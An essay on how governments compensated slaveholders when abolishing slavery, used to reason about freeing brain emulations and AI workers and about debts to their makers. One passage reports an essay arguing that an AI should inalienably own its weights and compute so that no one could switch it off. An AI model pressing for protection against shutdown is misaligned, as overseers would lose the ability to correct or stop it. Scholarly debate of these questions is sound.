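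The argument assumes that the reform is good and that people know in advance how the government will treat them. Abolition easily meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. A planter who bought slaves in Jamaica in 1750 had little reason to expect Parliament to free them, and refusing to pay his heirs in 1833 could not have changed what he did. The prospect of refusal could have influenced people who bought slaves after 1823, when Parliament had declared its intentions. Kaplow's reasoning is therefore more useful for deciding what a government should announce before an industry develops than for deciding how it should treat an established one.

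Promises of compensation can also protect an institution directly. Kaplow accepts that paying the losers may weaken opposition to a good reform, but adds that the payments tend to go to the politically influential, and that interest groups lobby harder for privileges if they expect compensation when they lose them. American slaveholders reasoned in much the same way. Stohler, in *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism* (2019), examined 81 state constitutions drafted between 1776 and 1860. Where proslavery delegates expected to keep control of government, they generally opposed clauses guaranteeing compensation for property, because these implied that a state could take slaves if it paid for them. Where they were less sure of their future, they supported the clauses, either to get a fair price or to make emancipation too expensive. A Maryland provision of 1837 allowed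 abolition only with full compensation and unanimous votes in both houses, both before and after an election.

### Paying a ransom

The signers in Philadelphia thought that paying planters anything would concede that the planters had owned people. The usual reply is that payment can be a ransom. Parents who pay a kidnapper do not admit that he owned their child, and the donors who freed Anthony Burns did not think his owner deserved their money. Trebilcock writes in *The political economy of policy transitions* that William Wilberforce and many other British abolitionists accepted compensation because they thought the 1833 Act would not pass without it.

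This reply answers the charge that payment always concedes title, since a legislature can pay and state in the same law that it recognises no property in human beings. But the comparison fits a government less well than a family, because parents have no power over a kidnapper, while slaveholders depended on the government's own courts and constables, as Burns's return to Virginia showed. A government can stop returning fugitives without paying the owners. It needs to pay a ransom only to prevent harm that owners could do without its help, through their votes, their militias or their ability to hide people.

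After a kidnapper takes a ransom, the family can still sue to get the money back, and the police can still arrest him. Britain never tried to recover any of the £20 million it paid slave owners, so it treated the payment as a settlement, whatever abolitionists called it in private.

A government may therefore sometimes pay slaveholders without endorsing slavery, but the ransom reply is no reason to pay them once they can no longer keep anyone enslaved.

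### How the United States came to pay nothing

Southern slaveholders had lost that power by the end of 1865, after the Confederacy surrendered and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. But the owners still had a legal argument. James Madison, who drafted the Takings Clause, had written in 1819 that the government could not constitutionally take slaves without just compensation. According to *Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment and Compensation for Emancipation of Slaves* (Blackman, 2014), many Southerners tried to claim compensation for the Emancipation Proclamation, and others did so after the Thirteenth Amendment. Congress estimated the total cost at between $1.6 billion and $2 billion, or roughly $400 to $500 for each person freed. The total was about half the value of all property in the South.

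The legal scholar Richard Aynes, whom Blackman quotes, argues that the public remembered *Dred Scott* too well to rule out a decision for the owners, even though Salmon Chase, a leading antislavery lawyer, was now chief justice. In that 1857 case, the Supreme Court had treated slaves as property under the Constitution. A court that awarded compensation would have had to affirm that they had been property until they were freed.

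George wrote in 1879 that the former owners had got no compensation, "nor did they clamor for any". Kleintop found that white Southerners did demand payment from the federal government, and that they fought for other policies that would recognise what abolition had cost them. Their persistence led to Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment. In a review of Kleintop's book, Noyalas explains that people later forgot these demands because former Confederates played them down. They wanted to present the war as a defence of states' rights, and having demanded payment for slaves would have undermined that account.

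The ban on compensation entered the Fourteenth Amendment in stages. On 6 December 1865 John Bingham, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed that neither the United States nor any state should pay debts contracted in aid of the rebellion, but his text did not mention slaves. Graber (2025), in *John Bingham's "Important" Amendment*, surveyed that month's newspapers and found that Republican editors wrote more often, and more favourably, about this proposal than about the one that grew into the amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Some Northerners feared that winter that a future Congress would compensate the slaveholders, according to *Fourteenth Amendment (Framing)*. By 30 April 1866 the congressional committee drafting the amendment had added a ban on claims for "loss of involuntary service or labor", according to the Quill Project's *United States Fourteenth Amendment & The Civil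 Rights Act of 1866*. The final text, which the National Constitution Center reproduces, bans "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave" and declares all such claims "illegal and void".

Congress had practical motives for barring compensation in Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment. It wanted to avoid a debt of up to $2 billion, and Republicans feared what former slaveholders and Northern Democrats might do together if they regained a majority. But the clause also applies to owners who had stayed loyal to the Union. A Congress that wanted only to punish rebels would have exempted them, so the effect of Section 4, at least, is consistent with the argument that owners were owed nothing because they never had valid title.

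In 1863 the War Department offered loyal owners in most border states up to $300 for each enslaved man who joined the army, provided that they freed him. In *Compensated Emancipation in Maryland during the Civil War*, an article for the Journal of the Civil War Era, Kleintop traces only 25 federal payments, worth $6,900 in all. A board in Maryland had approved another $235,383 that nobody received. The department spent $39,685 on salaries and offices for hearing claims, nearly six times as much as it paid to owners. During the debates on the Fourteenth Amendment, some Republicans offered to pay for the slaves as soon as their opponents could "call the dead to life". Section 4 of the amendment then voided the outstanding claims and stopped Maryland from paying further claims under its own law.

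Samuel Harrison, a Unionist slaveholder in Maryland, wrote afterwards that "faith was not kept by the Government with the loyal slave holders". His complaint was stronger than most because the government had offered him a specific sum to free a particular man, rather than leaving him to rely on a general law that might change. If nobody can own a person, the government should never have made the offer, but Kleintop credits it with building support for emancipation in Maryland, which abolished slavery in 1864. Breaking such a promise makes the next one less useful, since owners who expect the state to break its word have no reason to co-operate.

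Compensation remained a political issue for decades. Republicans warned voters that a Democratic victory would mean paying the slaveholders after all. In 1892 John H. Williamson, who had been born into slavery in Georgia, ran for Congress on a proposal to compensate both the former slaves and their former owners. Neither group was ever paid. Black soldiers received enlistment bounties, but Congress did nothing about the wages that Emerson thought the country owed.

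### Whether "any slave" includes an emulation

If the United States wanted to buy out the owners of emulations, it would have to deal with Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars paying claims for the emancipation of any slave. The committee's draft would have covered any involuntary labour, but the final version covers only slaves. Owners who wanted payment would argue that only a human being can be a slave. They could cite the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873, in which the Supreme Court remarked that the word "involuntary" can apply only to human beings. A federal court in California relied on that remark in 2012 when it dismissed a suit on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld. Neither case concerned emulations of human minds.

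Opponents of payment would emphasise the word "any". They could also cite *Perry v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court held that another part of Section 4, the guarantee of the national debt, covers more than Civil War debts.

The Thirteenth Amendment and Section 4 of the Fourteenth would probably either both apply to emulations or both not apply. If a court found that emulations are persons held as property, they would be slaves and both provisions would apply. If it found that they are not persons, neither provision would apply, and Congress could pay the owners any amount.

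If Congress declared emulations to be persons from a certain date, the question would be harder to decide. The owners would argue that they had held lawful property until then, but so had slaveholders in 1860, and Section 4 still bars their claims. A statute that described its purpose as ending slavery would therefore put the compensation it offered at risk. Legislators who wanted to pay would do better to buy the hardware and the templates and avoid the word "slavery". A court might well accept payment for the hardware, which is ordinary property. Payment for the templates would be more doubtful, because most of a template's value lies in the labour of its copies.

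### Brazil in 1888

Brazil refused to compensate slave owners in peacetime, while the United States refused to pay people it had just defeated. Brazil's experience is therefore better evidence of what owners do when a government frees their slaves without compensating the owners.

Slavery in Brazil was already collapsing by the time it was abolished in 1888. The number of slaves fell from about 1.5 million in 1872 to a little over 700,000 in 1887. A law of 1871 had freed children born to enslaved mothers but let owners keep them at work until they were 21, so owners received some compensation in labour. In 1887 thousands of slaves walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo, and army officers asked the government not to send soldiers after them. On 13 May the next year Princess Isabel, ruling while her father, Emperor Pedro II, was abroad, signed a law that ended slavery immediately and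 paid the owners nothing. Only nine members of the lower house had voted against it.

The owners did not take up arms. They petitioned for an indemnity, and their allies introduced bills to grant one, but none passed. The government offered planters cheap loans instead. Many of them turned to the republicans anyway, and in November 1889 army officers overthrew the monarchy. The officers had grievances of their own, and the republican movement was older than abolition, so the refusal to pay was one cause among several. Still, it had lost the emperor the support of the landowners who might have defended him.

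Brazil is evidence that a government can abolish slavery without paying the owners or fighting a war, at least once slaves are leaving and soldiers will not bring them back. It does not show that this would have worked in 1850, when slavery was much stronger. Brazil waited until the owners were weak, which made it the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery.

The republic did not pay the owners either. In November 1890 the finance minister, Rui Barbosa, rejected a proposal for a bank to indemnify them. He wrote that it would be fairer to compensate the former slaves, if that could be done without burdening the treasury, but he found no way to do it. The following month he ordered officials to burn the treasury's slavery records, which destroyed much of the evidence that owners or freed people would have needed to claim compensation.

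## The case for recovering the cost from the freed workers

A government as short of money as Brazil's was can still compensate owners by recovering the cost from the freed workers. The workers may owe their former owners further labour, or the state may pay the owners and recover the money from the workers' earnings. Taxpayers spend little, and owners who would fight an uncompensated law may accept this one. If an owner spent money bringing the worker into existence, by rearing a child or by scanning and training an emulation, repayment is also arguably fair because the worker has benefited from that spending.

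### Labour in the northern United States

At the time of the Revolution, fewer than one in ten of the half million slaves in the thirteen colonies lived in the North. According to the economic historian Jenny Bourne, New York had just over 20,000 and New Jersey close to 12,000. Pennsylvania passed the first gradual emancipation act in 1780. Under the text reproduced by Encyclopedia Virginia, every child born to an enslaved mother after that date became the servant of the mother's owner until the age of 28. The owner could transfer the child's service and punish the child like any indentured servant. People already enslaved stayed enslaved. New York followed in 1799, with terms of 28 years for men and 25 for women, and New Jersey in 1804, with terms of 25 years for men and 21 for women.

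The historian James Gigantino calls the New Jersey children "slaves for a term". In a passage quoted in the University of Arkansas' *Slavery in Northern U.S., Perceived to Have Ended Early, Persisted Well into 19th Century*, he writes that owners bought, sold and whipped them and separated them from their families, as they had with slaves before. Some Pennsylvania masters also claimed their servants' children. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin, 1973) cites an 1826 case in which the state's Supreme Court ruled that these children were free from birth, reasoning that the servitude might otherwise continue "to the end of the world".

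The long terms let owners recover the cost of raising a child from the child's later work. A slave child cost more than he or she produced until about the age of eight. Owners would lose money on every birth if the law freed children too early, and might abandon the babies, but they would profit if it freed them later than necessary. Goldin, who credits the idea to the economist Stanley Engerman, interprets the New York and New Jersey laws as attempts to set the age of freedom so that a newborn was worth exactly nothing to the owner.

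Interest accounts for much of the wait. Suppose a boy costs his owner $20 a year for eight years and then brings in $30 a year above his upkeep. Without interest, he has repaid the $160 by the time he is 14. At 10 percent, roughly the return Goldin thinks slaveholding earned, the owner doesn't break even until the boy is 23 and has brought in $450 above his upkeep. Early deaths push the age higher, because surviving children must also cover the cost of those who died.

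In 1974 Engerman and Robert Fogel published a calculation of who bore the cost of these laws. The owner of a male slave lost nothing, since the laws freed nobody who was already alive. The owner of a woman lost the value of her future children, which was about 10 percent of her price on average and at most 13 percent, when she was 20. Fogel and Engerman put the break-even age at 26, using figures for boys in the older Southern states around 1850, so a law that freed children at 26 would wipe out that 10 percent and no more. Women accounted for 43 percent of the value of all slaves, so owners as a group would lose 10 percent of 43 percent, or 4.3 percent of the total value. For the actual laws they cite estimates of 3.7 percent in Pennsylvania, 4.3 in New York and 6.2 in New Jersey, where the terms were shorter.

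Even these figures are upper limits. They assume that newborn slaves had a positive value before the laws passed, which is doubtful when owners could still import adults. They also assume that owners treated the children no worse than before. But an owner who will lose a worker at 28 has no financial reason to protect that worker's health at 40, and has a reason to extract more work before the worker leaves. Britain sent officials to its colonies to prevent this during the apprenticeship. Owners therefore kept about 95 percent of what they had, and the enslaved bore almost the whole cost. Adults remained slaves, and their children worked unpaid into their twenties.

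Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania* calls the 28-year term far too long and too profitable for masters. Slaveholders still campaigned against the legislators who had voted for the act, and in 1781 a new legislature considered repealing or weakening it. The bill failed, partly because black Pennsylvanians petitioned against it.

Owners could avoid even a small loss by moving people out of the state. Pennsylvania freed slaves brought in from elsewhere after six months, and Historic Hudson Valley's *Gradual Emancipation Acts* describes how George Washington, as president in Philadelphia, kept sending his slaves back to Mount Vernon before the six months were up. Other owners sold people to the South. Fogel and Engerman note that New York's black population, slave and free, grew by about 25 percent a decade between 1790 and 1810, then shrank by 2.4 percent in the 1810s, while the South's grew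 by 30 percent. They concluded that slavery declined in the North in substantial part because owners were selling people at high Southern prices. Goldin counts about 19,000 people missing from New York's slave population between 1800 and 1820, whom owners had freed, abandoned as children or smuggled south. She cites an estimate that smuggling one able-bodied slave earned £40 after costs.

Goldin's figure is a poor guide to the number of sales because it assumes that the slave population would otherwise have grown by a fifth every decade. Children born after the 1799 act were legally free, so the number of slaves would have fallen even without sales. Douma (2024), in *Sold South?*, allowed for this, for undercounting in the census and for ordinary death rates. He estimates that New Yorkers sold between 1,000 and 5,000 people south, a disproportionate number of them from Long Island and Manhattan.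 According to the New Amsterdam History Center, he sets out to overturn several older beliefs, including that the number was in the tens of thousands. His range is still between 5 and 25 percent of the people enslaved in New York in 1800. Gradual emancipation gives owners time to sell, and owners of emulations would need only minutes to do so.

### Wages and taxes

In 1839 Alexis de Tocqueville reported to the French Chamber of Deputies for a committee on colonial slavery. He opposed freeing only the newborn and recommended freeing everyone at once. The state would compensate the owners and recover the money through a levy on the freed people's wages. To collect it, the state would become their temporary guardian, hire them out to planters and keep part of their pay.

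In newspaper articles of 1843, Tocqueville supported a more cautious plan from a commission under the duc de Broglie. The commission valued some 250,000 slaves at about 1,200 francs each, or 300 million francs. The treasury would pay half, and the owners would recover the other half by keeping the slaves for ten more years. This second half came to a charge of 600 francs on every slave, including infants and the old. Tocqueville argued that if the slaves had a right to be free, the colonists had a right not to be ruined by their freedom.

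Neither plan became law. The decree that freed the slaves in 1848 put no levy on their wages, and the owners got less than half of the commission's valuation. The colonists had resisted both plans and would have done better to accept one.

When Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, the state paid landlords in bonds for the land that went to the peasants, then tried to recover the cost by charging the peasants 6 percent of that sum a year for 49 years. The payments were formally for land, but officials based the price on the dues the peasants had owed as serfs, so where the soil was poor they were paying largely for their own labour. Most villages owed the money jointly, so a peasant who wanted to leave usually needed the consent of the village, which would have to cover his share. Arrears grew, and the government reduced the payments in the 1880s and cancelled them from 1907.

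Haiti's people had freed themselves in a revolution that ended with independence in 1804. In April 1825 Charles X of France agreed to recognise that independence in exchange for lower duties on French trade and 150 million francs, payable in five yearly instalments, to compensate the former colonists for their lost estates. Slaves had made up most of the value of those estates. Fourteen warships carried the king's terms to Port-au-Prince, and President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted them.

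Each instalment was about six times the Haitian government's yearly revenue. To pay the first, Haiti borrowed 30 million francs through French bankers but received only 24 million. It soon defaulted, and in 1838 France cut the remaining balance to 60 million francs, payable over thirty years. Coffee growers paid much of the debt through export taxes, and Boyer tried to keep exports up by binding farm workers to the estates with his Rural Code of 1826. In 2022 *The New York Times* put the total paid on the indemnity and the first loan at about 112 million francs, and estimated that these payments had cost Haiti at least $21 billion in growth. The growth estimate depends on the untestable assumption that the money would have stayed in the Haitian economy and grown with it.

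The indemnity bought Haitians recognition and some safety from invasion, but it freed nobody. By the 1880s, when Haiti finished paying, nearly everyone taxed for it had been born free. French owners had enslaved these taxpayers' grandparents but had not created the taxpayers, so the argument that a worker should repay the cost of being created cannot justify the debt.

### Proposals for artificial workers

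Companies that build artificial workers have a far stronger case for recovering their costs from the freed workers than any slaveholder had. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want AI systems that can do human work to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. They are writing about AI that companies train, not emulations, and their aim is to benefit humans. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that unfree workers put in little effort, invent little and end up in the wrong jobs, while their owners get rich. One objection is that nobody would pay to build an AI that immediately went to work for itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that the companies could still be compensated, possibly with a share of the AIs' earnings, though they don't specify a rate or a time limit.

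Taking a share of a freed worker's earnings works like an income tax. An AI that hands over 60 percent of its earnings has much less reason to work hard than one that hands over 5 percent. At a high enough rate, the problems that Salib and Goldstein blame on unfree labour would return. A fixed debt has less effect on effort, because the worker keeps everything it earns beyond the instalment, but the worker bears the whole risk of a bad year.

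Either arrangement needs a contract that binds both sides. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are now the property of the companies that make them. An AI could offer to split its income with the company, but the company could break the agreement and take all of it without penalty. If the AI had contract and property rights, it could sue. The company would also benefit, because it could hold the AI to its side of the agreement.

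In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi would leave repayment to the workers' goodwill. AIs would be entitled to wages, so a company could recover the costs of training and running them only if they chose to send money back. To recover those costs, companies would have to train AIs that want to repay them. Assadi expects that only aligned AIs, whose goals match what their makers intend, would do this, so giving AIs rights would make it more profitable to solve the alignment problem.

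The incentive is real, but it is narrower than an incentive to give AIs good values, because a company would earn most from an AI devoted to the company, whatever the AI thought of everyone else. It is also hard to call a payment voluntary when the recipient designed the payer to want to make it. Companies would have less power to shape an emulation's motives, since these would be copied from an existing person. They could still choose whom to scan, and unusually grateful or submissive volunteers would be worth more to them, which is the kind of selection Caplan feared.

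*Against Coercion*, an essay of November 2026, argues that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that this right should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. An AI could still owe money under such a rule, but a creditor could never repossess it or switch it off for missing a payment. Lenders would charge more for a loan without collateral, and some would refuse to lend.

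### Dividing the debt among copies

A slave child in New York had to repay the cost of one upbringing, but all the copies of an emulation could split the cost of a single scan and training, so each might owe very little.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to scan and train one template. Each copy earns $10,000 a year after upkeep and pays half of that, $5,000, towards its share of the cost. The unpaid balance carries 5 percent annual interest.

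| Copies | Debt of each copy | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | Never, because interest takes the whole payment |
| 20,000 | $50,000 | About 14 years |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | About 2 years |
| 1 million | $1,000 | About 11 weeks |
| 10 million | $100 | About a week |

With a million copies, the workers could buy themselves out in less than three months. A company that had earned back its $1 billion training cost before emancipation would have nothing left to recover. Under an open-ended earnings share, however, a million copies giving up only 10 percent of their surplus would pay the company $1 billion a year. That would cover the training cost in about a year, but the payments would continue for as long as the copies worked.

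All copies of the template would have to share a single debt, which would end once they had repaid the total. If the company instead charged each new copy $1,000 on starting, it would collect $10 billion from ten million copies for a template that cost $1 billion. A shared debt is also the only practical kind for copies that run for just a few hours, since none of them could pay off a debt alone.

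Investors would say $1 billion is too low because it leaves out the projects that failed. If only one attempt in ten produces a useful worker, the one that succeeds has to bring in about $10 billion to make the investment worthwhile. Each of a million copies would then owe $10,000, and repayment would take about two years instead of eleven weeks. Because a company would profit by exaggerating its failure rate, it would be hard to get an honest estimate from it.

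Falling wages are a greater threat to the copies. The table assumes that each copy earns the same surplus however many there are, but in Hanson's scenario wages barely exceed upkeep. If each of ten million copies earned a surplus of only $10 a year and paid half of it, the $5 would just cover the interest on its $100 share of the debt, and the copies would never pay the debt off. Each copy would also want more copies to share the debt, even though they would drive down its pay. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce without oversight, because AIs could soon outnumber humans, and that restriction would also limit this copying.

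### Whether existence can be a loan

Critics can object to even a small debt because the worker never agreed to it. The New York children did not choose to be born into service, and the Haitian coffee growers had signed nothing. If freed people must hand over part of their earnings to their former owners, critics say, the owners still profit from their work even though they can no longer force them to do it by violence.

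A creator can reply that the worker owes the debt in return for being created. Nobody would have paid for the scan without expecting a return, so the worker would otherwise never have existed, and it is better to have a good life with a debt than never to exist.

This reply justifies far too much. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them $50,000 for a slave. The child's life is worth living and would not have happened otherwise, yet almost everyone thinks the couple and the buyer have done something terrible. If the child had to pay for the benefit of existing, the price could be everything the child ever earned, as long as life remained worth living. Parents also give their children existence, at considerable expense. Some legal systems require adults to support destitute parents, but none lets parents charge their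 children for raising them.

The law sometimes charges people for benefits they never requested. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that two surgeons could claim a fee for operating on a man who was unconscious after a streetcar accident and died without waking. The court reasoned that a patient in that condition would want help, and that the law could treat him as if he had promised to pay for it. But it limited the surgeons to the reasonable value of their services and would not let a jury consider how rich the man was. By analogy, a creator might recover the cost of the scan and the training, but not a share of what the worker later earned. The analogy is imperfect, because the patient already existed and had an interest in being saved, while the copy did not exist before the scan and so had no interests.

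Emulations, unlike enslaved children, may have consented to their debt. The person whose brain is scanned can agree to it beforehand, and every copy will remember agreeing. Whether the promise binds the copies depends on whether each of them is the person who made it. The volunteer also has a conflict of interest, because the company could pay a fee to the original human, who keeps it while the copies do the work. A fairer contract would cap the total debt and let the copies vote on any later change.

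How the creditor collects matters as much as consent. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court defined peonage, which federal law forbids, as compulsory service "based upon the indebtedness of the peon to the master". A court may order deductions from a free worker's wages to repay a debt, but nobody may force the worker to stay in a job until the debt is paid. The northern service terms and Tocqueville's guardianship would fail that test. A capped deduction from an emulation's pay might pass if the emulation chose its own employer and kept enough for upkeep.

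That last condition is essential for emulations. A human debtor who leaves a bad job can look for another one, with family or public relief to fall back on. An emulation that cannot pay for hardware and power stops running, so a creditor who also supplies the hardware can force it to work without threatening it. A worker under Hanson's debt arrangement would then be little freer than one under full control. The debt would be safer for workers if the law guaranteed each copy enough computing to live on while it looked for work, but somebody would have to pay for this, and charging the workers was attractive mainly because it cost the taxpayer almost nothing.

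## How Britain paid slaveholders in 1833 and why they accepted

The plan the British government put to Parliament in May 1833 would have lent money to the planters and required the slaves to buy their freedom with up to twelve years of further labour. By the end of August, Parliament had replaced the loan with a gift of £20 million from the British public and cut the twelve years to six at most. The owners co-operated, although their colonial assemblies had resisted reform for ten years.

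### The planters' position

At Christmas 1831 about 60,000 slaves in Jamaica rose against the planters. Baker writes in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, an article for the History of Parliament, that reports of the authorities' brutality in crushing the revolt led to calls in the Commons for immediate emancipation, to prevent a civil war in the colonies. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished most of the rotten boroughs, constituencies with very few voters where planters had been able to place allies. More than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won seats at the next election. According to Hansard, one speaker in the 1833 debates counted 1.2 million signatures on petitions against slavery.

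The planters were also short of money, which Stanley blamed on overproduction. In his speech of 14 May, reported in Hansard, he said the West Indian colonies had exported 1.43 million hundredweight of sugar in 1803 and 3.79 million in 1831. Britain was now importing about a million hundredweight a year more than it wanted. Tariffs protected colonial sugar in Britain, but planters had to sell the surplus abroad, and the foreign price pulled down the British price.

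Many planters had mortgaged their estates to merchants in London. An Act of Parliament had let creditors seize slaves for debt since 1732, but this security was losing value. The estate in Stanley's speech that sold in 1832 for £1,400, about one year's produce, had once secured a mortgage of £5,000 or £6,000. A lender who foreclosed on an estate like that would have recovered perhaps a quarter of the loan, so they had good reason to prefer a payment from the government.

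### From a loan to a grant

Stanley first planned to lend the planters £15 million. He chose this sum because it was ten times their combined yearly profit from sugar, rum and coffee, which he estimated at £1.5 million from the planters' own returns. Their slaves would become apprentices for up to twelve years. They would work three-quarters of a ten-hour day in exchange for food, clothing and lodging, and earn wages for the remaining quarter.

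The plan included a check on what owners could claim. Each owner would set a price on each worker and then pay one-twelfth of that price a year for the worker's free time. A worker priced at £48 would earn £4 a year, which would add up to the full price of freedom after twelve years. Naming a high price would commit the owner to paying high wages, while a low price would let the worker go free for less.

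The loan was the weak point. On 11 June 1833 Stanley told the House that he had intended the workers to repay it from their wages, while also paying their own price by instalments. Twelve years' wages covered only the price, leaving nothing for the loan. *The Spectator* of 1 June doubted that anyone in England expected "a shilling of this money" to come back, and asked why ministers did not call it a gift.

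Ministers soon raised their offer from £15 million to a grant of £20 million. In the debate of 11 June, as Hansard reports it, MPs disagreed widely about the right sum. Buller thought £4 million or £5 million would be enough if the slaves worked off their own price. Pryme calculated £17.5 million, and Lord Sandon, who spoke for the planters, £25 million. The West India interest, the lobby of planters and merchants, had first claimed £44 million. A minister, probably the chancellor of the exchequer, Lord Althorp, said the lobby had promised its cordial co-operation at £20 million. An amendment to go back to £15 million failed by 304 votes to 56, and the House approved the £20 million by 286 to 77.

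The government would pay nothing in any colony until abolition had taken effect there. This gave slaveholders a reason to press their assemblies to act, since delaying the law also delayed compensation. Barbados and the Virgin Islands were slow to ratify the Act, and slaveholders there waited longer for their money.

In July the owners lost part of what they had bargained for. Buxton moved to shorten the apprenticeship, and the government defeated him by only 158 votes to 151. The next day ministers offered to reduce the term to seven years for plantation workers and five for the rest, while the grant stayed at £20 million. *The Spectator* of 27 July 1833 reported that the West Indians accused Stanley of breaking faith with them. He admitted it and said the Commons would not let him keep his word.

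### What the apprentices had to do

The government wanted to avoid a confrontation with the planters and to keep the sugar estates supplied with labour, and apprenticeship served both aims at the slaves' expense. King's Collections, a site run by King's College London, traces these aims to the example of Haiti, where emancipation had come through war and the sugar economy had collapsed.

The Act became law on 28 August 1833 and took effect on 1 August 1834. It made every slave aged six or over an apprentice of the same owner (Irish Statute Book, *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*). Field workers had to serve up to 45 hours a week until August 1840, and everyone else had to serve until August 1838. Owners still had to feed, clothe and house them. An owner could sell an apprentice's remaining service or leave it in a will, but could not separate families or send anyone to another colony. Apprentices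 could buy their release at an appraised price even if the owner objected.

Children under six became free at once, but a magistrate could bind a child without adequate support to the mother's employer until the age of 21. The Crown could pay up to a hundred special magistrates, who had no ties to the planters, to enforce all this.

Viscount Howick had drawn up an emancipation plan at the Colonial Office and resigned when Stanley's plan replaced it. He told the Commons that slaves work out of fear and for somebody else's benefit, and that apprentices would do the same. Buxton asked what would make people work without the whip or wages. Stanley had already partly answered this when he told Sir Robert Peel, in reply to a question, that apprentices who broke their contracts would still face corporal punishment, but only if a magistrate ordered it. In the West Indies, apprenticeship ended for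 everyone on 1 August 1838, two years earlier than planned for field workers.

### How the commissioners priced people

Stanley's self-correcting prices disappeared with the loan. The Act set up a fixed pot instead, and commissioners in London divided it in three steps:

1. They worked out the average price of a slave in each of the nineteen colonies, using sales over the eight years to the end of 1830. They left out any sale with special conditions that might have affected the price.
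2. They multiplied the average price by the number of slaves on the colony's latest register. This gave the total value of the slaves in each colony, and each colony received a share of the £20 million in proportion to it.
3. Within each colony, they sorted slaves into classes, such as field labourers, and set an average value for each class. An owner's payment depended on how many people he held in each class.

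The Irish Statute Book's text of the valuation clause sets out the first two steps. The eight-year period ended a year before the Jamaican revolt, so the panic that followed did not lower the prices. Using the existing registers also made it harder for owners to claim for slaves who did not exist. Because the total compensation was fixed, such claims would have taken money from other owners rather than the Treasury.

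The Bank of England handled the payments, and Anson and Bennett (2022) studied its ledgers. Their paper, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, gives the sums for four colonies that received their compensation in government stock. The payments per person in the table are each sum divided by the number of slaves.

| Colony | Slaves | Share of the £20 million | Payment per person | Average value per person |
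|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 82,807 | £1,734,353 | £20.94 | About £47 |
| Mauritius | 68,613 | £2,112,632 | £30.79 | £69.71 |
| Cape of Good Hope | 38,427 | £1,247,401 | £32.46 | £73.50 |
| Virgin Islands | 5,192 | About £73,000 | About £14 | £31.81 |

The last row corrects an error in Anson and Bennett, who give the Virgin Islands' share as £165,143. That is the full value of the enslaved people there (5,192 people at £31.81 each). The share must have been smaller, because the account that paid the claims of all three smaller colonies held only about £77,000 more than the shares of Mauritius and the Cape.

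A slaveholder in Mauritius therefore received nearly 50% more per person than one in Barbados. Barbados was an old sugar colony with exhausted soil, while Mauritius was booming because Britain had cut the duty on its sugar to the Caribbean rate in 1825. Its sugar exports rose from 426 tons in 1812–14 to 33,784 tons by 1830–34, and planters there would pay more for workers who produced more. British law largely prevented owners from moving slaves between colonies, so prices did not even out. At the Cape, most owners held only a few slaves. *When Cape Slavery Ended* (2020) notes that the 1807 ban on imports had raised the value of those already there.

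Rates were higher still in British Guiana. Draper records that John Beckles Hyndman received £41,543 for 791 people on two plantations there, more than £52 each and two and a half times the rate in Barbados. Demerara, the main part of British Guiana, was also where people were dying fastest from sugar work. By Stanley's figures, its slave population fell from 72,722 to 67,741 over about nine years while its sugar output rose by nearly a quarter. In Barbados the slave population grew. Because compensation followed market prices, the government paid the most per head to owners who had been getting the most out of each worker, regardless of the harm to those workers.

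A flat payment like Denmark's would have been just under £25 per enslaved person. Owners in Barbados would have received about £4 more per person, while those in Mauritius, the Cape and British Guiana would have received less.

### What share of the value owners received

The payment per person was 44 percent of the average value in both Mauritius and the Cape. The percentage must have been the same in every colony, because each colony's share was proportional to its valuation. This implies that the commissioners valued all the slaves at about £45.3 million, close to the £44 million that the West India lobby had first asked for. The lobby had therefore asked for roughly the full market price, and owners accepted a little under half of it in cash.

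Slaveholders also received the apprentices' labour, worth roughly £3.60 a year for each apprentice. The slaves were valued at £45.3 million, or about £56 each for some 800,000 people. If owners paid ten times a slave's yearly surplus over upkeep, the multiple Stanley used for his loan, that surplus was about £5.60. Howick put a Jamaican slave's supplies at 45 to 52 shillings a year, a low figure because slaves grew much of their own food. Adding upkeep of £2.50 to the surplus gives a yearly product of £8.10. The Act's 45 hours were three-quarters of a sixty-hour week, so an apprentice produced about £6.10 and still cost £2.50, which left the owner £3.60.

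Six years of that surplus, discounted at 10 percent, were worth about £16 in 1834, or 28 percent of the slave's value. Adding the cash brings the owners' compensation to about 72 percent. But apprenticeship ended after four years, so they got about £11 in labour, for a total of 64 percent.

These estimates are sensitive to the rate of return. If slaveholding earned 5 percent instead of 10, six years of labour would add only 13 percent to the owners' 44 percent. The estimates are probably a little high because they treat everyone as a field worker, though young children went free and domestic workers had shorter terms.

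These percentages all compare the payment with prices from the 1820s, which had fallen a long way by 1833. Owners outside Mauritius and the Cape received about £16.65 million, or eleven years of the profits that Stanley reported for the West Indies. Valued at ten times annual profit, the whole West Indian business, including the land, mills and slaves, would have been worth £15 million. On that measure, the owners received more than the value of the whole business and still kept the land and mills. The planters had a motive to understate their profits, since they were asking for relief, and a better sugar price would have raised those profits. Even so, the offer would have seemed generous to an owner who compared it with what a buyer would have paid in 1833.

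### Borrowing £20 million

The Act allowed the Treasury to raise the money by selling redeemable perpetual annuities (Irish Statute Book, loan clause), which were bonds that paid interest for ever unless the government chose to buy them back. In 1835 a syndicate of London financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore raised £15 million, and owners in Jamaica, British Guiana and other major Caribbean colonies received cash from it. The government covered the other £5 million by issuing more of an existing bond, the 3.5% Reduced Annuities, to owners in Barbados, Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands.

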